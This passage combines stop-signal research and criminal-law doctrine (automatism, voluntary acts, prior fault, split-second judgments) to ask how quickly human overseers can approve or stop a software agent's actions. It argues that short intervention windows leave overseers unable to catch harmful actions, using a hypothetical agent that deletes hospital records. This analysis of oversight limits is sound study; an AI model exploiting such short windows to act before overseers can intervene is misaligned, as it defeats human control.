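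The same reasoning works for other failure rates. If a person makes 200 ordinary presses and fails on 45% of stop trials, the 90th fastest press marks when the stop process finishes. Healthy young adults typically have stop-signal reaction times of 175 to 250 ms.

These times may explain the result of the duel. A red light that appears 200 ms before the muscle becomes active gives people about as long as they need to stop. The point of no return may therefore reflect how long people take to respond to a light, rather than a moment when the brain commits to the movement.

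The model also shows how quickly the chance of stopping falls as the signal comes later. The table assumes that the person always needs 200 ms to stop, and that her go times follow a bell curve with an average of 300 ms and a standard deviation of 50 ms. (Real go times have a longer tail of slow responses.)

| Stop signal comes after | Press escapes if faster than | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|---|
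| 0 ms | 200 ms | 98% |
| 50 ms | 250 ms | 84% |
| 100 ms | 300 ms | 50% |
| 150 ms | 350 ms | 16% |
| 200 ms | 400 ms | 2% |

Increasing the delay from 50 to 150 ms makes an attempt to cancel the action likely to fail instead of likely to succeed, even though the stop process is equally fast in every row.

As in the duel, people in a 2024 experiment sometimes reversed a movement they had already begun. Ramawat, Marc and colleagues, in *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control*, had 19 people hold down a mouse button and lift the finger on a go signal, unless a stop signal followed. The stop signal came an average of 213 ms after the go signal when people stopped cleanly and 310 ms after it when they failed to stop. The average was 264 ms on trials where a force sensor showed the finger starting to lift and then pressing down again.

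People also stopped more often when they started from a firm press (55% of the time, compared with 50% from a light press). Their stopping time hardly changed, but they took longer to begin lifting the finger (510 ms, compared with 476 ms), which gave them more time to cancel the lift.

People can sometimes cancel a longer movement well after it has started. In *Failing to attend versus failing to stop* (Hannah, Muralidharan and Aron, 2022), people moved a mouse pointer to a target, which took about 400 ms. They could halt the pointer at any stage before it reached the target, unless the movement was practically complete.

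The stopping time depends on how researchers measure it. In six of their participants, Ramawat and colleagues found that the muscles responded to the stop signal after 122 ms and finger force changed after 171 ms, while the race model estimated 262 ms. The model's estimate may be longer because the basic version assumes that every failure to stop happens when the stop process finishes too late, although sometimes that process never starts.

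### Stops that never start

Researchers call this a trigger failure. A person who does not register the stop signal, or does not grasp what it means, never begins to cancel. Matzke, Love and Heathcote (2016), in *A Bayesian approach for estimating the probability of trigger failures*, show how to separate such lapses from slow stopping. If $p$ is the probability of a trigger failure, then

$$P(\text{stop}) = (1 - p) \times P(T_{\text{go}} > D + S)$$

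When $p$ is 15%, the chance of stopping drops from 98% to 83% in the top row of the table and from 50% to about 43% in the middle row. An earlier signal makes it easier to win the race but can't raise the chance of stopping above 85%. Researchers who overlook these lapses will also overestimate how long stopping takes.

According to Hannah and colleagues, trigger failures occur on about 4 to 18% of stop trials in button tasks, but only about 1% in their mouse task. The rate therefore depends heavily on the task, even among healthy adults who know that stop signals are coming.

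Inattention seems to be a large part of the explanation. *Reliability of triggering the stop process is related to prefrontal-subthalamic hyperdirect pathway recruitment* reports that people with more trigger failures, in which the stop never starts, also miss more go signals, which researchers usually regard as lapses of attention. *Failures of cognitive control or attention* reanalyses experiments in which people with schizophrenia appeared to stop more slowly than others. Some of the difference came from trigger failures, and some from stops that started late.

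Faint stop signals take longer to detect, which adds to the stopping time, and people may miss them. Verbruggen and colleagues therefore recommend obvious stop signals unless researchers want to study perception or attention.

People also tend to stop more slowly when stop signals are rare. Van den Wildenberg and colleagues report that stopping is generally slower when the signals come on 17% of trials than when they come on 33%. But in one experiment, where cues before each trial gave the chance of a stop signal as 0, 24 or 35%, stopping times were similar.

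People who expect stop signals often slow their presses, even when researchers tell them not to wait. They generally need longer to stop when they have to tell signals apart, for instance by stopping for a high tone but not for a low one.

### When the action belongs to a machine

An overseer can cancel her own press of "approve", or she can stop what the machine is doing. The laboratory results apply directly to the first. Suppose she habitually approves requests about a second after they appear. If she needs 200 ms to cancel, anything that might change her mind has to register in the first 800 ms. At the average reading speed, she can read about three words in that time. If one of them alarmed her, she could still stop her finger, but she would read the rest of the description too late to cancel.

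An overseer trying to stop a machine can't slow it down by being cautious, as people in the stop-signal task slow their own presses. She also has to make a movement, such as pressing a "stop" button, rather than just withhold one. Pressing it takes about 0.23 seconds even when there is nothing to choose.

Before an overseer can cancel an action, she needs to detect the problem and understand it. In laboratory experiments, the researchers have already chosen the reason to stop and signal it with a red light or a tone, so $t_{\text{understand}}$ in the inequality for the intervention window is only the time it takes to recognise a colour or a sound. An overseer watching a software agent may see only a command to delete a folder, and must work out whether anyone still needs the files.

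A reliable alarm could save the overseer some of the time she needs to understand what is happening. She could decide beforehand to press "stop" whenever it sounded, much as people in the duel had agreed to stop on red. But if many alarms are false, she again needs time to work out which ones to act on.

Laboratory stopping times are therefore a lower bound on the time an overseer needs. If a machine's intervention window is shorter than about a fifth of a second, even an alert overseer will usually react too late. A window of half a second might allow a trained response to an obvious alarm, but nobody could consider whether a folder should be deleted in that time.

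Even the lower bound comes from favourable conditions. Hannah and colleagues recruited 40 people for their first experiment and excluded 17 because their performance did not meet the criteria for the analysis. In a study of over 12,000 people that van den Wildenberg and colleagues describe, stopping took about 365 ms for those aged 18 to 24 and 411 ms for those over 60. All of these people knew that a stop signal might come within the next few seconds, whereas an overseer of a reliable system may wait months for an alarm that matters.

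## Voluntary acts and automatism: what criminal law counts as a person's own action

Judges were deciding which movements count as a person's own actions long before anyone recorded a readiness potential. A man whose arm flies out during a seizure and breaks a bystander's nose has committed no crime, but if he throws a punch he probably has, even though his arm may follow the same path. Courts do not distinguish these cases by whether he consciously decided to move. If they did, criminal law would support premise (1), and an overseer who approved requests without thinking would not be acting at all.

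### Why a crime needs a voluntary act

The textbook section *Voluntary Act* defines an "act", as American lawyers usually do, as a muscular contraction. Pulling a trigger, blinking and moving the tongue to speak are all acts, but thinking about a murder is not. An act does not include its results. If a bomber blows up a house with someone asleep inside, the bomber's acts are placing the dynamite and working the detonator. Prosecutors must prove separately that the victim died and that the bomber had a guilty state of mind about the death. A few offences require no guilty state of mind, but even these require a voluntary act.

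White (2008), in *Brave New World*, an article about weapons and the law of war, gives two traditional reasons for requiring a voluntary act. The first is that nobody could prove what another person was thinking, so a law against wicked thoughts would be unworkable. The second is that such a law would be unfair, since a person who has wicked thoughts but never acts on them harms nobody, and may deserve more credit than someone who was never tempted. White writes that French and Islamic law have similar requirements. Under Islamic law, a killing by an unconscious person is homicide by mistake, which is punished less severely than murder.

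Neither reason quite explains the case of the man with the seizure, because he did cause harm and witnesses saw it. *Voluntary Act* quotes a better explanation from the legal scholar Sanford Kadish. Someone who pleads that an act was involuntary admits that his body moved but denies responsibility for the movement, much as he would if a branch had swung in the wind and hit someone.

The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin thought that voluntary movements follow a conscious wish to make them, which is close to premise (1). The textbook calls this too simple, because movements result from complicated processes that nobody starts just by wishing. Modern rules do not depend on Austin's theory.

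### The Model Penal Code and the word "habitual"

The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template for state legislatures, sets out the requirement in section 2.01. Nobody is guilty of an offence unless liability rests on "conduct which includes a voluntary act", or on a failure to do something the person was physically able to do. The Code does not define "voluntary" directly. Instead, it lists what is not voluntary:

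- a reflex or convulsion
- a movement during unconsciousness or sleep
- conduct during hypnosis, or resulting from hypnotic suggestion
- any other movement that is not a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual"

Hawaii's legislature turned this list into a definition. Justia's *2013 Hawaii Revised Statutes* (2013) defines a voluntary act as a bodily movement "performed consciously or habitually" as a result of the defendant's effort or determination. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *4.2 Voluntariness*, Australia's federal code, which lacks that phrase, treats conduct as voluntary only if it is a product of the person's will. Impaired consciousness makes conduct involuntary only if it deprives the person of the will to act.

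The words "or habitual" cover many everyday actions. *Voluntary Act* gives the examples of a chain-smoker who lights a cigarette without thinking and a commuter who changes lanes at the same spot every evening without noticing. Both act voluntarily, so if the commuter hits a motorcyclist, she cannot escape liability by showing that she never decided to change lanes.

Section 2.01 also covers omissions and possession. Failing to act can be a crime only if the definition of the offence says so or another law imposes a duty to act. Possession counts as an act if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of her control over it for long enough to have been able to get rid of it. If a stranger drops a bag of drugs into the lap of a woman sitting in a car and the police open the door a second later, she has probably not possessed it in this sense.

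The rules on omission and possession thus contain something like an intervention window, but the Code sets no minimum time for movements. A button press that takes a quarter of a second is as voluntary as one that follows an hour's thought. The Code therefore treats the two main kinds of overseer differently. An overseer in the loop who approves a harmful action makes a movement, and it does not matter how little time she had. An overseer on the loop who lets the same action through makes no movement, so she can be liable only if she had a legal duty to stop the action and was physically able to. She could not have stopped it within a tenth of a second. If she had two seconds, she could have pressed the button but might not have understood why she should. The Code's wording does not settle whether she was then "physically capable", and a court would probably consider her lack of understanding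 when deciding whether she was at fault.

### Automatism

Lord Denning gave the best-known definition of automatism in *Bratty v. Attorney General of Northern Ireland* (1961), a House of Lords murder appeal. George Bratty had strangled an 18-year-old woman and told the police that "a sort of a blackness" had come over him. Doctors thought he might have had an attack of psychomotor epilepsy. After the jury rejected his plea of insanity, he argued that the jurors should have considered automatism as a separate defence.

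Denning's definition covers muscle movements "without any control by the mind", such as a spasm, a reflex or a convulsion, and acts by a person who is not conscious of what he is doing, as in concussion or sleepwalking.

He then narrowed the category. An act is not involuntary just because the person cannot remember it, could not resist the impulse, or did not intend or foresee the consequences. Prosecutors may presume that an act was voluntary until the defence produces some evidence, usually medical, that it was not. They must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was voluntary. An operator who truthfully told a court that she had no memory of approving an air strike would need other evidence that her act was involuntary.

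Bratty lost because the only cause his doctors had suggested was a disease of the mind, which the law treated as insanity. Denning kept automatism separate from insanity to protect the public. A successful plea of automatism sets the defendant free, and he did not want to free someone whose violence might recur. He compared two men who had each attacked a family member with a hammer for no reason. Charlson, who may have had a brain tumour, went free, but the jury found Kemp, who had hardened arteries, guilty but insane. Denning thought the court had handled Kemp's case correctly. The two men may have had equally little control over their arms, so a verdict of automatism does not depend only on how much control the defendant had.

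Many of the other cases involve driving. In *Hill v Baxter* (1958), Baxter was accused of dangerous driving and remembered nothing between an early point in his journey and the moments after a crash. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted that someone who has a stroke or an epileptic fit may have his hands on the wheel and still not be driving. He also cited an example from an earlier case, in which a swarm of bees attacks the driver. But he thought that Baxter had become drowsy and should have stopped. Another judge, Pearson, reasoned that Baxter must have been driving because he had covered a substantial distance without incident, which takes skill.

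The driver in the swarm is awake, knows that the car is leaving the road, and wants to prevent it but cannot. An act can therefore be involuntary even when the person is fully conscious of it.

Someone with very little awareness can also act voluntarily. A lorry driver ran into cars parked on the hard shoulder of a motorway and killed two people. An expert witness, Professor Brown, described a condition called "driving without awareness", which repetitive sights on long, straight, flat roads can cause. A law report in The Independent describes it as a trance-like state with reduced or imperfect awareness. The jury acquitted the driver, and the Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law. In *A-G Ref (No 2 of 1992)*, the court held that the jury should never have considered automatism, because that defence requires "a total destruction of voluntary control". Brown had accepted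 that a driver in this state can still steer.

This test is harsh because it can punish a driver who had a little control left but could not have avoided the crash. It also fits badly with the rule about sleepwalkers. Kenneth Parks, a Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to his in-laws' home, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. Canada's courts acquitted him on evidence that he had been asleep throughout, though many sleep experts doubt that he was. If he was asleep, he still had at least as much control over his steering as the lorry driver did. England's Law Commission, in *The defence of insanity*, calls the case law on automatism incoherent.

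Even so, the cases give a rough minimum. A person acts voluntarily if she is awake and her mind has some control over her limbs. She does not need to have decided on the particular movement or weighed reasons for it. American courts might not check even this much. Hamilton (2011), in *Reinvigorating Actus Reus*, reviewed their cases and found the voluntary act requirement weak and often ignored.

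### The startled finger

Reactions to a sudden threat are harder to classify, because they are faster than any deliberation but come from someone who is awake and holding the weapon. The leading example is *Ryan v The Queen*, a 1967 Australian case that Justice Gaudron discusses in the High Court of Australia's *Murray v The Queen* (2002). While robbing a service station, Ryan pointed a loaded and cocked rifle at the attendant with one hand and tried to tie him up with the other. The attendant moved suddenly, Ryan's finger pressed the trigger, and the shot killed the attendant. Ryan said he had not meant to fire.

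The judges upheld his conviction for murder but disagreed about why. Chief Justice Barwick accepted that Ryan might have pressed the trigger in a reflex, which would not be a voluntary act. But he thought a jury could treat pointing the gun as the act that caused the death, and Ryan had certainly done that voluntarily. Justices Taylor and Owen thought pressing the trigger could not be separated from everything that led up to it, including loading the rifle and leaving the safety catch off.

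Justice Windeyer took the more radical view that pressing the trigger was itself voluntary. He thought the idea of a reflex did not apply to a man who had put his finger on the trigger of a loaded rifle and pointed it at someone. One of his reasons was that anyone in that position could foresee firing in response to a sudden threat. That is a good reason to blame Ryan, but it doesn't show that the act was voluntary, because people can also foresee things they do involuntarily, such as falling asleep. His other reason bears more directly on overseers. Ryan might not have fired if he had had time to think, but Windeyer doubted that the act was involuntary "merely because the mind worked quickly and impulsively". The legal commentator Elliott compared Ryan to a tennis player reaching for a difficult shot, who does not consciously plan the stroke but certainly makes it voluntarily.

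The comparison makes Ryan's pull of the trigger seem a little more voluntary than it was. The tennis player wants to hit the ball and has practised the stroke for years, whereas Ryan said he did not want to fire at all. Gaudron thought Windeyer's view had much merit, but left juries to decide whether a particular reflex was an unwilled act.

Practised movements are easier to classify in law, but they pose a problem for some philosophers. One theory of action holds that moving the body is the most basic thing a person can intend to do, and that everything else she does follows from it. Yet people tie their laces and speak with little or no conscious idea of the movements involved, as Child (2020) notes in *Defence of a basic voluntary act requirement in criminal law*. The legal philosopher Antony Duff objects more broadly that a precise definition of "act" makes the voluntary act requirement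 too narrow for the whole of criminal law, while a definition broad enough to cover it all leaves the requirement without content. Child replies that courts don't need a complete theory of action, only a voluntary movement (or a voluntary failure to move) from which to trace responsibility. They can then ask what the person was thinking, what the circumstances were and what resulted.

### The habitual click

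Suppose that an overseer has approved 99 harmless requests from a software agent, each in about half a second. She approves the hundredth just as quickly, and the agent deletes a hospital's patient records. She was awake and clicked out of habit, so the click is voluntary under criminal law, like a commuter's habitual lane change. But it would have been just as voluntary if the screen had been blank, so its voluntariness cannot show that she controlled the deletion.

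Whether the deletion was her act is a separate question, which depends on how a court describes what she did. In another case that Gaudron cites, Windeyer distinguished merely pressing a trigger from pressing the trigger of a gun one knows to be loaded, which is "discharging the firearm". Similarly, a court could say that the overseer pressed a key, approved a request or deleted the records. The agent could not have gone ahead without her, so she helped to cause the deletion. But the electricity supply was also necessary, and she had about as much influence as it did on which request went through.

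Fault is a third matter, and here her state of mind counts. The *Model Penal Code* distinguishes four levels of fault. She acts purposely if her conscious aim is to delete the records, and knowingly if she is aware that the click is practically certain to delete them. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of deleting them. She acts negligently if she should have been aware of such a risk and, in failing to notice it, falls far below the care a reasonable person would take in her situation.

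The habitual clicker has neither purpose nor knowledge. She may be reckless if she knew that the agent sometimes proposed destructive actions and stopped reading anyway. She can be negligent even if she never thought of the danger. But if requests arrived every five seconds all day, a reasonable person might also have missed the destructive one. Time pressure can therefore reduce her fault even when it doesn't affect whether she acted voluntarily.

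The table applies these distinctions to five overseers. The answers are likely ones under the Code's definitions, not rulings by a court.

| What happens | Voluntary movement? | Is the deletion her act? | Is she at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seizure throws her hand onto "approve" | No | No | No, unless she knew of the risk |
| She approves by habit, without reading | Yes | Arguable | Perhaps reckless or negligent |
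| She reads a false description and approves | Yes | Arguable | Probably not |
| She reads an accurate description and approves | Yes | Probably | Yes, she acts knowingly |
| She fails to press "stop" within a tenth of a second | She makes none | No | No, unless for taking on the job |

Three of the five click voluntarily. Only the one who reads an accurate description controls what happens to the records in any useful sense.

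### Weapons that fire on a brain signal

A weapon that reads its operator's brain could fire without any finger movement. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began a programme on brain–machine interfaces in 2002. By then, a monkey with sensors in its brain had moved a robotic arm 950 kilometres away. White asks what would happen if a pilot killed civilians with a drone that fired in response to brain signals.

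The drone might fire as soon as the pilot's brain recognised a target, which takes about 200 ms and can happen before the pilot is aware of seeing anything. Telling a fighter from a civilian would probably take longer. The drone might instead fire on the pilot's readiness potential, or on a computer's prediction of what the pilot was about to choose. White cites an experiment in which such predictions were right 71% of the time.

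White starts from the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, under which the wilful killing of protected people is a war crime. On his reading of the case law, prosecutors must prove both a voluntary act and a guilty state of mind. He then uses Libet's timings and idea of a conscious veto to argue that a weapon triggered by early brain activity leaves the pilot no time to veto the shot. The pilot might therefore have made no conscious choice to kill or to refrain, and prosecutors might be unable to prove the act or the state of mind.

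The treaty does not settle this because its drafters could not agree on a definition of the criminal act and left it out. Judges would have to work out why they require an act. If they require one only because nobody can prove thoughts, a recording of the pilot's brain activity might supply the proof and make the requirement unnecessary. The requirement still applies if its purpose is fairness, and the pilot may then go free.

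Later experiments weaken White's argument for this conclusion but strengthen the conclusion itself. In the duel with the computer, people could still cancel a press after the readiness potential had begun. If Schurger and colleagues are right about random drift, many similar rises in brain activity fade without any movement. A weapon that fired on the readiness potential would therefore sometimes carry out attacks that the pilot would have called off or was never going to make. In such cases, the pilot may have made no decision at all, rather than a conscious decision that came too late. The weapon might also respond to idle impulses and miss a considered decision to fire, since the readiness potential in the charity experiment was clear only before arbitrary choices. These points strengthen Blankertz and colleagues' warning against triggering critical actions with such signals.

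The law professor Stephen Morse thinks findings like Libet's change little in criminal law. In the reply that White reports, Morse argues that the law sets its own criteria for responsibility, which do not depend on how the brain produces a movement. "Brains do not commit crimes; people commit crimes," he writes. He adds that courts will almost never have a recording of a defendant's brain from the time of the crime.

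Morse seems right about ordinary movements. A habitual movement can be voluntary under the *Model Penal Code* without any conscious decision, so it hardly matters that the brain began to prepare a movement half a second early. Libet's students flexed their wrists voluntarily in the Code's sense, whichever account of the readiness potential is correct. White answers that a brain-controlled weapon probably would leave a recording, and that such evidence could unsettle the ideas behind the law's criteria. He is probably right about the recording, but it would show that this particular weapon fires before the pilot can stop it, not that people in general act involuntarily.

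Greenbaum, in *Is Criminal Law Both Redundant and Inconsistent?* (2018), takes the opposite view to Morse. People who use brain-controlled devices could escape liability by arguing that the device's software predicted the movement, or that the signal came from a stage of planning before any conscious command. Greenbaum considers the division between voluntary and involuntary acts untenable because so much behaviour falls in between. As a stopgap, he would drop it from the Code and treat all criminal acts as voluntary. But a boundary with unclear cases can still be worth keeping if there are clear cases on both sides. The defence is rare, so the change would affect few defendants, but those few, such as a driver who has a stroke, would lose their main protection against offences that require no guilty state of mind.

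White and Greenbaum are concerned with whether a court could convict the operator. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, considers whether an army may use such a weapon at all, under the treaty rule that requires states to review new weapons. In one design, the soldier fires a remote machine gun by imagining that he presses a button. In the other, he watches images that change every 200 to 500 ms, and the gun fires when his brain reacts to a target, before he is aware of it. Koecke finds the first design lawful and the second unlawful. (Koecke, like White, assumes that brains recognise targets faster than computers. That no longer holds for most image recognition, which removes much of the reason to build the second design.)

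The soldier with the reactive gun has plenty of advance control. He can learn in training where his reactions go wrong, choose when to use the weapon, limit how many targets it may shoot and disconnect at any time. But he cannot veto a particular shot. Koecke borrows the example of a man without a uniform who fires a rifle near soldiers to shoot a wolf that has taken one of his goats. A soldier who has to give a conscious command can hesitate and look again, but the reactive gun may already have fired.

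Koecke considers the objection that soldiers do not reason at length in combat either, and accepts that they may sometimes judge proportionate force without conscious thought. Even if tests showed that a soldier's reactions nearly always matched his later judgement, Koecke thinks this would not be enough, because the law demands constant care to spare civilians and the army could let the same soldier decide consciously. Koecke adds that if deciding consciously slowed the soldier, the ban would slow the enemy equally, which assumes that the enemy obeys it.

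Koecke's verdict supports premise (1) more than anything in the automatism cases does. The commuter who changes lanes by habit makes no conscious decision, but she could notice the motorcyclist and steer back. The reactive gun removes that possibility. Premise (1) requires only the ability to stop an action, even if the person doesn't use it, so it is consistent with the law counting habitual acts as a person's own.

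The design that Koecke finds lawful would pose a problem in an American criminal court. The soldier decides to fire and knows what he is doing, but he only imagines the movement, and the *Model Penal Code* defines an act as a bodily movement. Judges would probably still treat the firing as an act, since few people would accept that a deliberate killing was not an act because the killer kept still.

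White proposes holding people other than the pilot responsible. Under the existing doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can be guilty of war crimes that they knew or had reason to suspect their subordinates were committing and did nothing to prevent. White would extend this doctrine to the people who develop and approve weapons that carry an unreasonable risk of such crimes. Otherwise, he fears, states would have an incentive to build weapons that make it impossible to convict anyone of the resulting crimes.

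## Earlier choices and split-second decisions in law

A driver whose arm jerks the wheel during a seizure makes no voluntary movement, so he would go free if a court looked only at the moment of the crash. But prosecutors may charge him with something he did while he could still choose, such as starting the car when he knew he might have a seizure. Lawyers call this prior fault. An overseer with two seconds to stop a machine is awake and can move her hand, but she may have little more chance than the driver to choose well, and in her case too somebody made choices beforehand.

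### Decina's decision to drive

The best-known American case is *People v. Decina* (1956), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Actus Reus*. Emil Decina was driving alone through Buffalo, New York, when his car swerved, mounted the pavement at 50 or 60 miles an hour and hit a group of schoolgirls, killing four. He told a doctor that his right hand had begun to jerk, which he recognised as a warning of a seizure, and that he had lost consciousness while trying to steer to the kerb. He had lost consciousness in four or five seizures the year before, the last one six months before the crash.

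New York law made it a crime to kill someone by driving in a "reckless or culpably negligent manner". Decina argued that the indictment described no crime, and the state's highest court disagreed by four votes to three. Judge Froessel wrote for the majority that Decina knew a seizure could strike at any time and knew what an uncontrolled car could do. By driving anyway, with nobody beside him, he consciously took the risk. It made no difference that he was unconscious when the car hit the girls. Otherwise, Froessel argued, a man could drink heavily, hope for the best and escape prosecution because he had passed out before the crash. Froessel would not have blamed a driver who had a first attack without warning. (Decina still got a new trial, because the doctor should not have repeated what his patient told him.)

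Froessel's reasoning fits the *Model Penal Code*, which requires only that a person's conduct include a voluntary act. Decina's did, because he chose to drive. In a companion case, *People v. Eckert*, Burke (1956) describes the indictment of a driver whose seizures came without warning. He had no sign, such as a jerking hand, that he should pull over, so he could be at fault only for driving at all.

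Judge Desmond, dissenting in *Decina*, objected that nobody can be reckless while unconscious. The statute punished a manner of driving, and the indictment did not allege that Decina had driven badly before his seizure. If driving at all was the offence, Decina committed it every time he drove, even if nothing happened. Desmond thought people with diabetes, heart disease or a tendency to sneezing fits might be committing it too, and none of them could know in advance whether they were breaking the law. He wanted better licensing rules instead.

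There is also the moral objection that Decina did not choose the crash. Another driver with the same illness could have taken the same road that afternoon, had no seizure and gone home unpunished. Froessel answered that the statute did not require Decina to foresee the exact course of events, and that if he had meant to kill, the crime would have been murder. The lesser charge matched his choice to put other people at risk. This seems right for someone who had blacked out several times in the previous year. Froessel's answer doesn't explain why luck should decide who goes to prison, but the same is true of speeding drivers, only some of whom hit anyone. Desmond's worry about people with milder conditions is harder to answer, because the majority did not say how likely a seizure has to be for the driver to be liable.

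Courts can avoid some of this vagueness when the earlier mistake is more specific. In a later New York state court case, a driver failed to take his epilepsy medication one day in 2015, had a seizure while driving, and killed three pedestrians. The court found it reasonably foreseeable that driving without the medication would lead to deaths.

### Drink and sleep

Claude Utter, a war veteran in Washington state, drank wine and whisky for much of a day and fatally stabbed his son. He remembered nothing between drinking with a friend and being in jail. Another edition of Open Casebook's *Actus Reus* reprints his appeal, in which he argued that training for jungle warfare had left him with an automatic reaction to people who came up behind him. The judges accepted that an unconscious movement is not an act in law, but said that people who make themselves unconscious by drinking have no complete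 defence. They also found no evidence of what had set off the supposed reaction, and upheld his conviction for manslaughter.

Falling asleep at the wheel is similar, except that tiredness usually builds up gradually. The court in *Smith v. Czescel* therefore looked at the time before a driver dozed off, asking whether he had been negligent "in permitting himself to fall asleep". In *Abreu v. F.E. Development*, a Florida appeal court confirmed that drivers who lose consciousness unexpectedly are generally not negligent. But the court would not let that defence succeed without a trial, because it was unclear how sudden the driver's blackout was and whether anyone could have foreseen it.

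New Jersey changed its vehicular homicide law after a van driver who had been awake for 30 hours killed a 20-year-old student, Maggie McDonnell, and received a $200 fine. The amended version of the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning vehicular homicide and amending N.J.S.2C:11-5* (2003) allows but does not require a jury to infer recklessness if the driver fell asleep or had gone more than 24 hours without sleep. Los Angeles Times' *Driving While Drowsy?* reports that the law defines anyone who drives after that long without sleep as reckless, which is roughly what the bill said before it was amended.

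A rule about hours awake is practical because drivers can know before setting out that they have not slept. Once on the road, tired drivers may doze off while believing they are awake, according to Rutgers University's *Sleep deprivation can cause drivers to doze*, so they may never notice their last chance to pull over. Only New Jersey and Arkansas had such laws in March 2024, according to GHSA's *Drowsy Driving*.

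### How quickly a killer can deliberate

Courts in murder cases have had to consider how much time a decision needs. In 1794, Pennsylvania divided murder into two degrees and kept the death penalty for the first, which included any "willful, deliberate and premeditated" killing. Most American states followed. Some courts then required almost no premeditation. According to LexPlug's *State v. Schrader*, William Schrader stabbed a shop owner 51 times during an argument about a German sword. In 1982, West Virginia's highest court said in his case that a person could premeditate in the "twinkling of an eye", and that premeditation meant only that the killing was intentional.

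The same court reversed its position in 1995. Dale Guthrie, a dishwasher, had taken out a knife and fatally stabbed a co-worker in the neck after the man teased him and flicked him on the nose with a wet towel. The trial judge told the jury that an intention to kill "need exist only for an instant". Writing for the court in *State of West Virginia v. Dale Edward Guthrie*, Cleckley (1995) rejected that instruction because it left no difference between first-degree and second-degree murder. He quoted an earlier judgment that called instantaneous deliberation "a contradiction in terms". He held that first-degree murder requires some time between forming the intention and killing, so that the killer has an opportunity to reflect.

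Cleckley refused to say how much time is needed. Under the jury instruction he approved, the interval need only be long enough for the killer to be "fully conscious of what he intended". Workman (1995), a judge who agreed with the result, wrote separately, insisting that any interval is enough, however short. The court decided that a rational jury could find that Guthrie premeditated in the time it took to open the knife and strike, and so could convict him of first-degree murder. It overturned his conviction mainly because of the prosecutor's improper remarks and questions. The West Virginia Supreme Court of Appeals (2023) still applies Cleckley's rule.

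The rule therefore affects the evidence a jury should look for more than it affects the length of time. Cleckley suggested signs of planning, a motive in the killer's earlier dealings with the victim, and a manner of killing that suggests a prior design. Juries have to infer reflection from this evidence because they cannot observe it, much as the researchers in the charity experiment checked people's key presses against their earlier ratings. An overseer's log might offer similar evidence if it showed that she opened the relevant file before approving its deletion.

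*Guthrie* gives premise (2) some support, because it treats deliberation as something that takes time. But that time only distinguishes first-degree from second-degree murder. Someone who kills intentionally on impulse is still guilty of second-degree murder, which by then carried 10 to 40 years in West Virginia. American courts hold people responsible for what they do intentionally, whether or not they deliberated first.

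### Emergencies and split-second judgments

When someone acting in a hurry causes harm without intending to, the usual legal question is whether they were careful enough. Negligence law compares them with a reasonable person in the same circumstances. Under the sudden-emergency rule, those circumstances include having no time to think. If a child runs into the road and a driver swerves into a parked van, the jury should consider what a reasonable driver might have done at that moment, even if a better choice is obvious afterwards. The driver can't rely on the rule if her own carelessness, such as speeding past a school, caused the emergency. Some American states have dropped the separate jury instruction on sudden emergencies, on the ground that the ordinary standard already takes the circumstances into account.

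The US Supreme Court made a similar allowance for police officers in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). In excessive-force claims, courts ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the point of view of an officer at the scene, allowing for the "split-second judgments" police often make in situations that are tense, uncertain and changing fast. Courts must also ignore anything the officer learned only later, which can hurt or help him. FLETC's *Part II*, a training text for US federal police, explains that if Connor, the officer, had discovered the next day that Graham had a violent criminal record, this could not have justified the force he used.

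*Graham* did not make clear how far back a court should look. According to Nahmod (2025), some federal appeals courts considered only the moment of the threat, while most looked at the whole encounter. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the disagreement in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025).

In April 2016, Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes on a highway outside Houston because his rental car had unpaid tolls. After less than two minutes of conversation, Felix told Barnes to get out. Barnes opened the door but turned the engine back on. As the car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill with his gun drawn and shouted at Barnes not to move. He fired two shots into the car without being able to see inside, the first of them two seconds after he had jumped onto the sill. Barnes managed to stop the car but died at the scene.

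Barnes's mother sued and lost in the lower courts, which followed a rule that let them consider only those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car and could reasonably fear for his life. Judge Higginbotham, who wrote the appeal court's opinion, also wrote a separate one saying he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he had been free to consider what came before it.

The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two-second limit. Justice Kagan wrote that the inquiry "has no time limit", although the situation at the moment of the shooting will often matter most. Earlier events can make an ambiguous movement seem more or less threatening, so considering them can favour the officer. In a previous case, the Court found it reasonable for police to shoot a driver whose car had almost stopped, partly because he had just led them on a dangerous five-minute chase. Four justices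 added that an officer whose suspect drives off has only seconds to decide and no safe option.

The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without ruling on whether the shooting was reasonable. It also declined to decide whether Felix's jump onto the car should count against him because it helped create the danger. Drivers who cause their own emergencies cannot rely on the sudden-emergency rule, but *Barnes* does not establish the same limit for police.

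### The two-second overseer

Suppose a software agent announces each action two seconds before carrying it out, and an overseer can press "stop" in that time. At the average reading speed, two seconds is enough to read about eight words. The agent announces that it will delete a hospital's patient records, and the overseer does nothing.

If a court treated this as an emergency, it would compare her with a reasonable overseer who also had two seconds, and who might well have missed the danger too. A criminal conviction would need more than her failure to notice. In *People v. Faucett* (2022), summarised in the New York Appellate Digest, a New York appeal court held that criminal negligence requires the defendant to have done something blameworthy that helped to create the risk, even if someone dies.

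The overseer may have made the relevant choice earlier, by coming to work after 30 hours awake or by muting an alarm. If she did neither, the reasoning in *Decina* suggests that responsibility lies with whoever gave her a two-second task. Courts sometimes convict people who were elsewhere when the harm occurred. New York Appellate Digest's *Defendant, Who Was in Charge of Renting Out the Limousine* reports the case of a man who did not keep a limousine's brakes in good repair. The brakes failed and 20 people died, including the driver. An appeal court upheld the man's manslaughter convictions. A stop button that nobody can press in time is a little like those brakes, because it can't prevent the harm either.

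The comparison with Decina is weaker than it looks, because Decina himself knew about the seizures, decided to drive and sat at the wheel. In a company, one manager may set the delay, another may choose the agent and a third may decide how many actions each overseer handles. Perhaps none of them knows enough to see the danger. The overseer's only earlier choice may have been to take the job, possibly when she still had a minute for each action. Blaming her for that would be like blaming Desmond's motorists whenever they start their cars.

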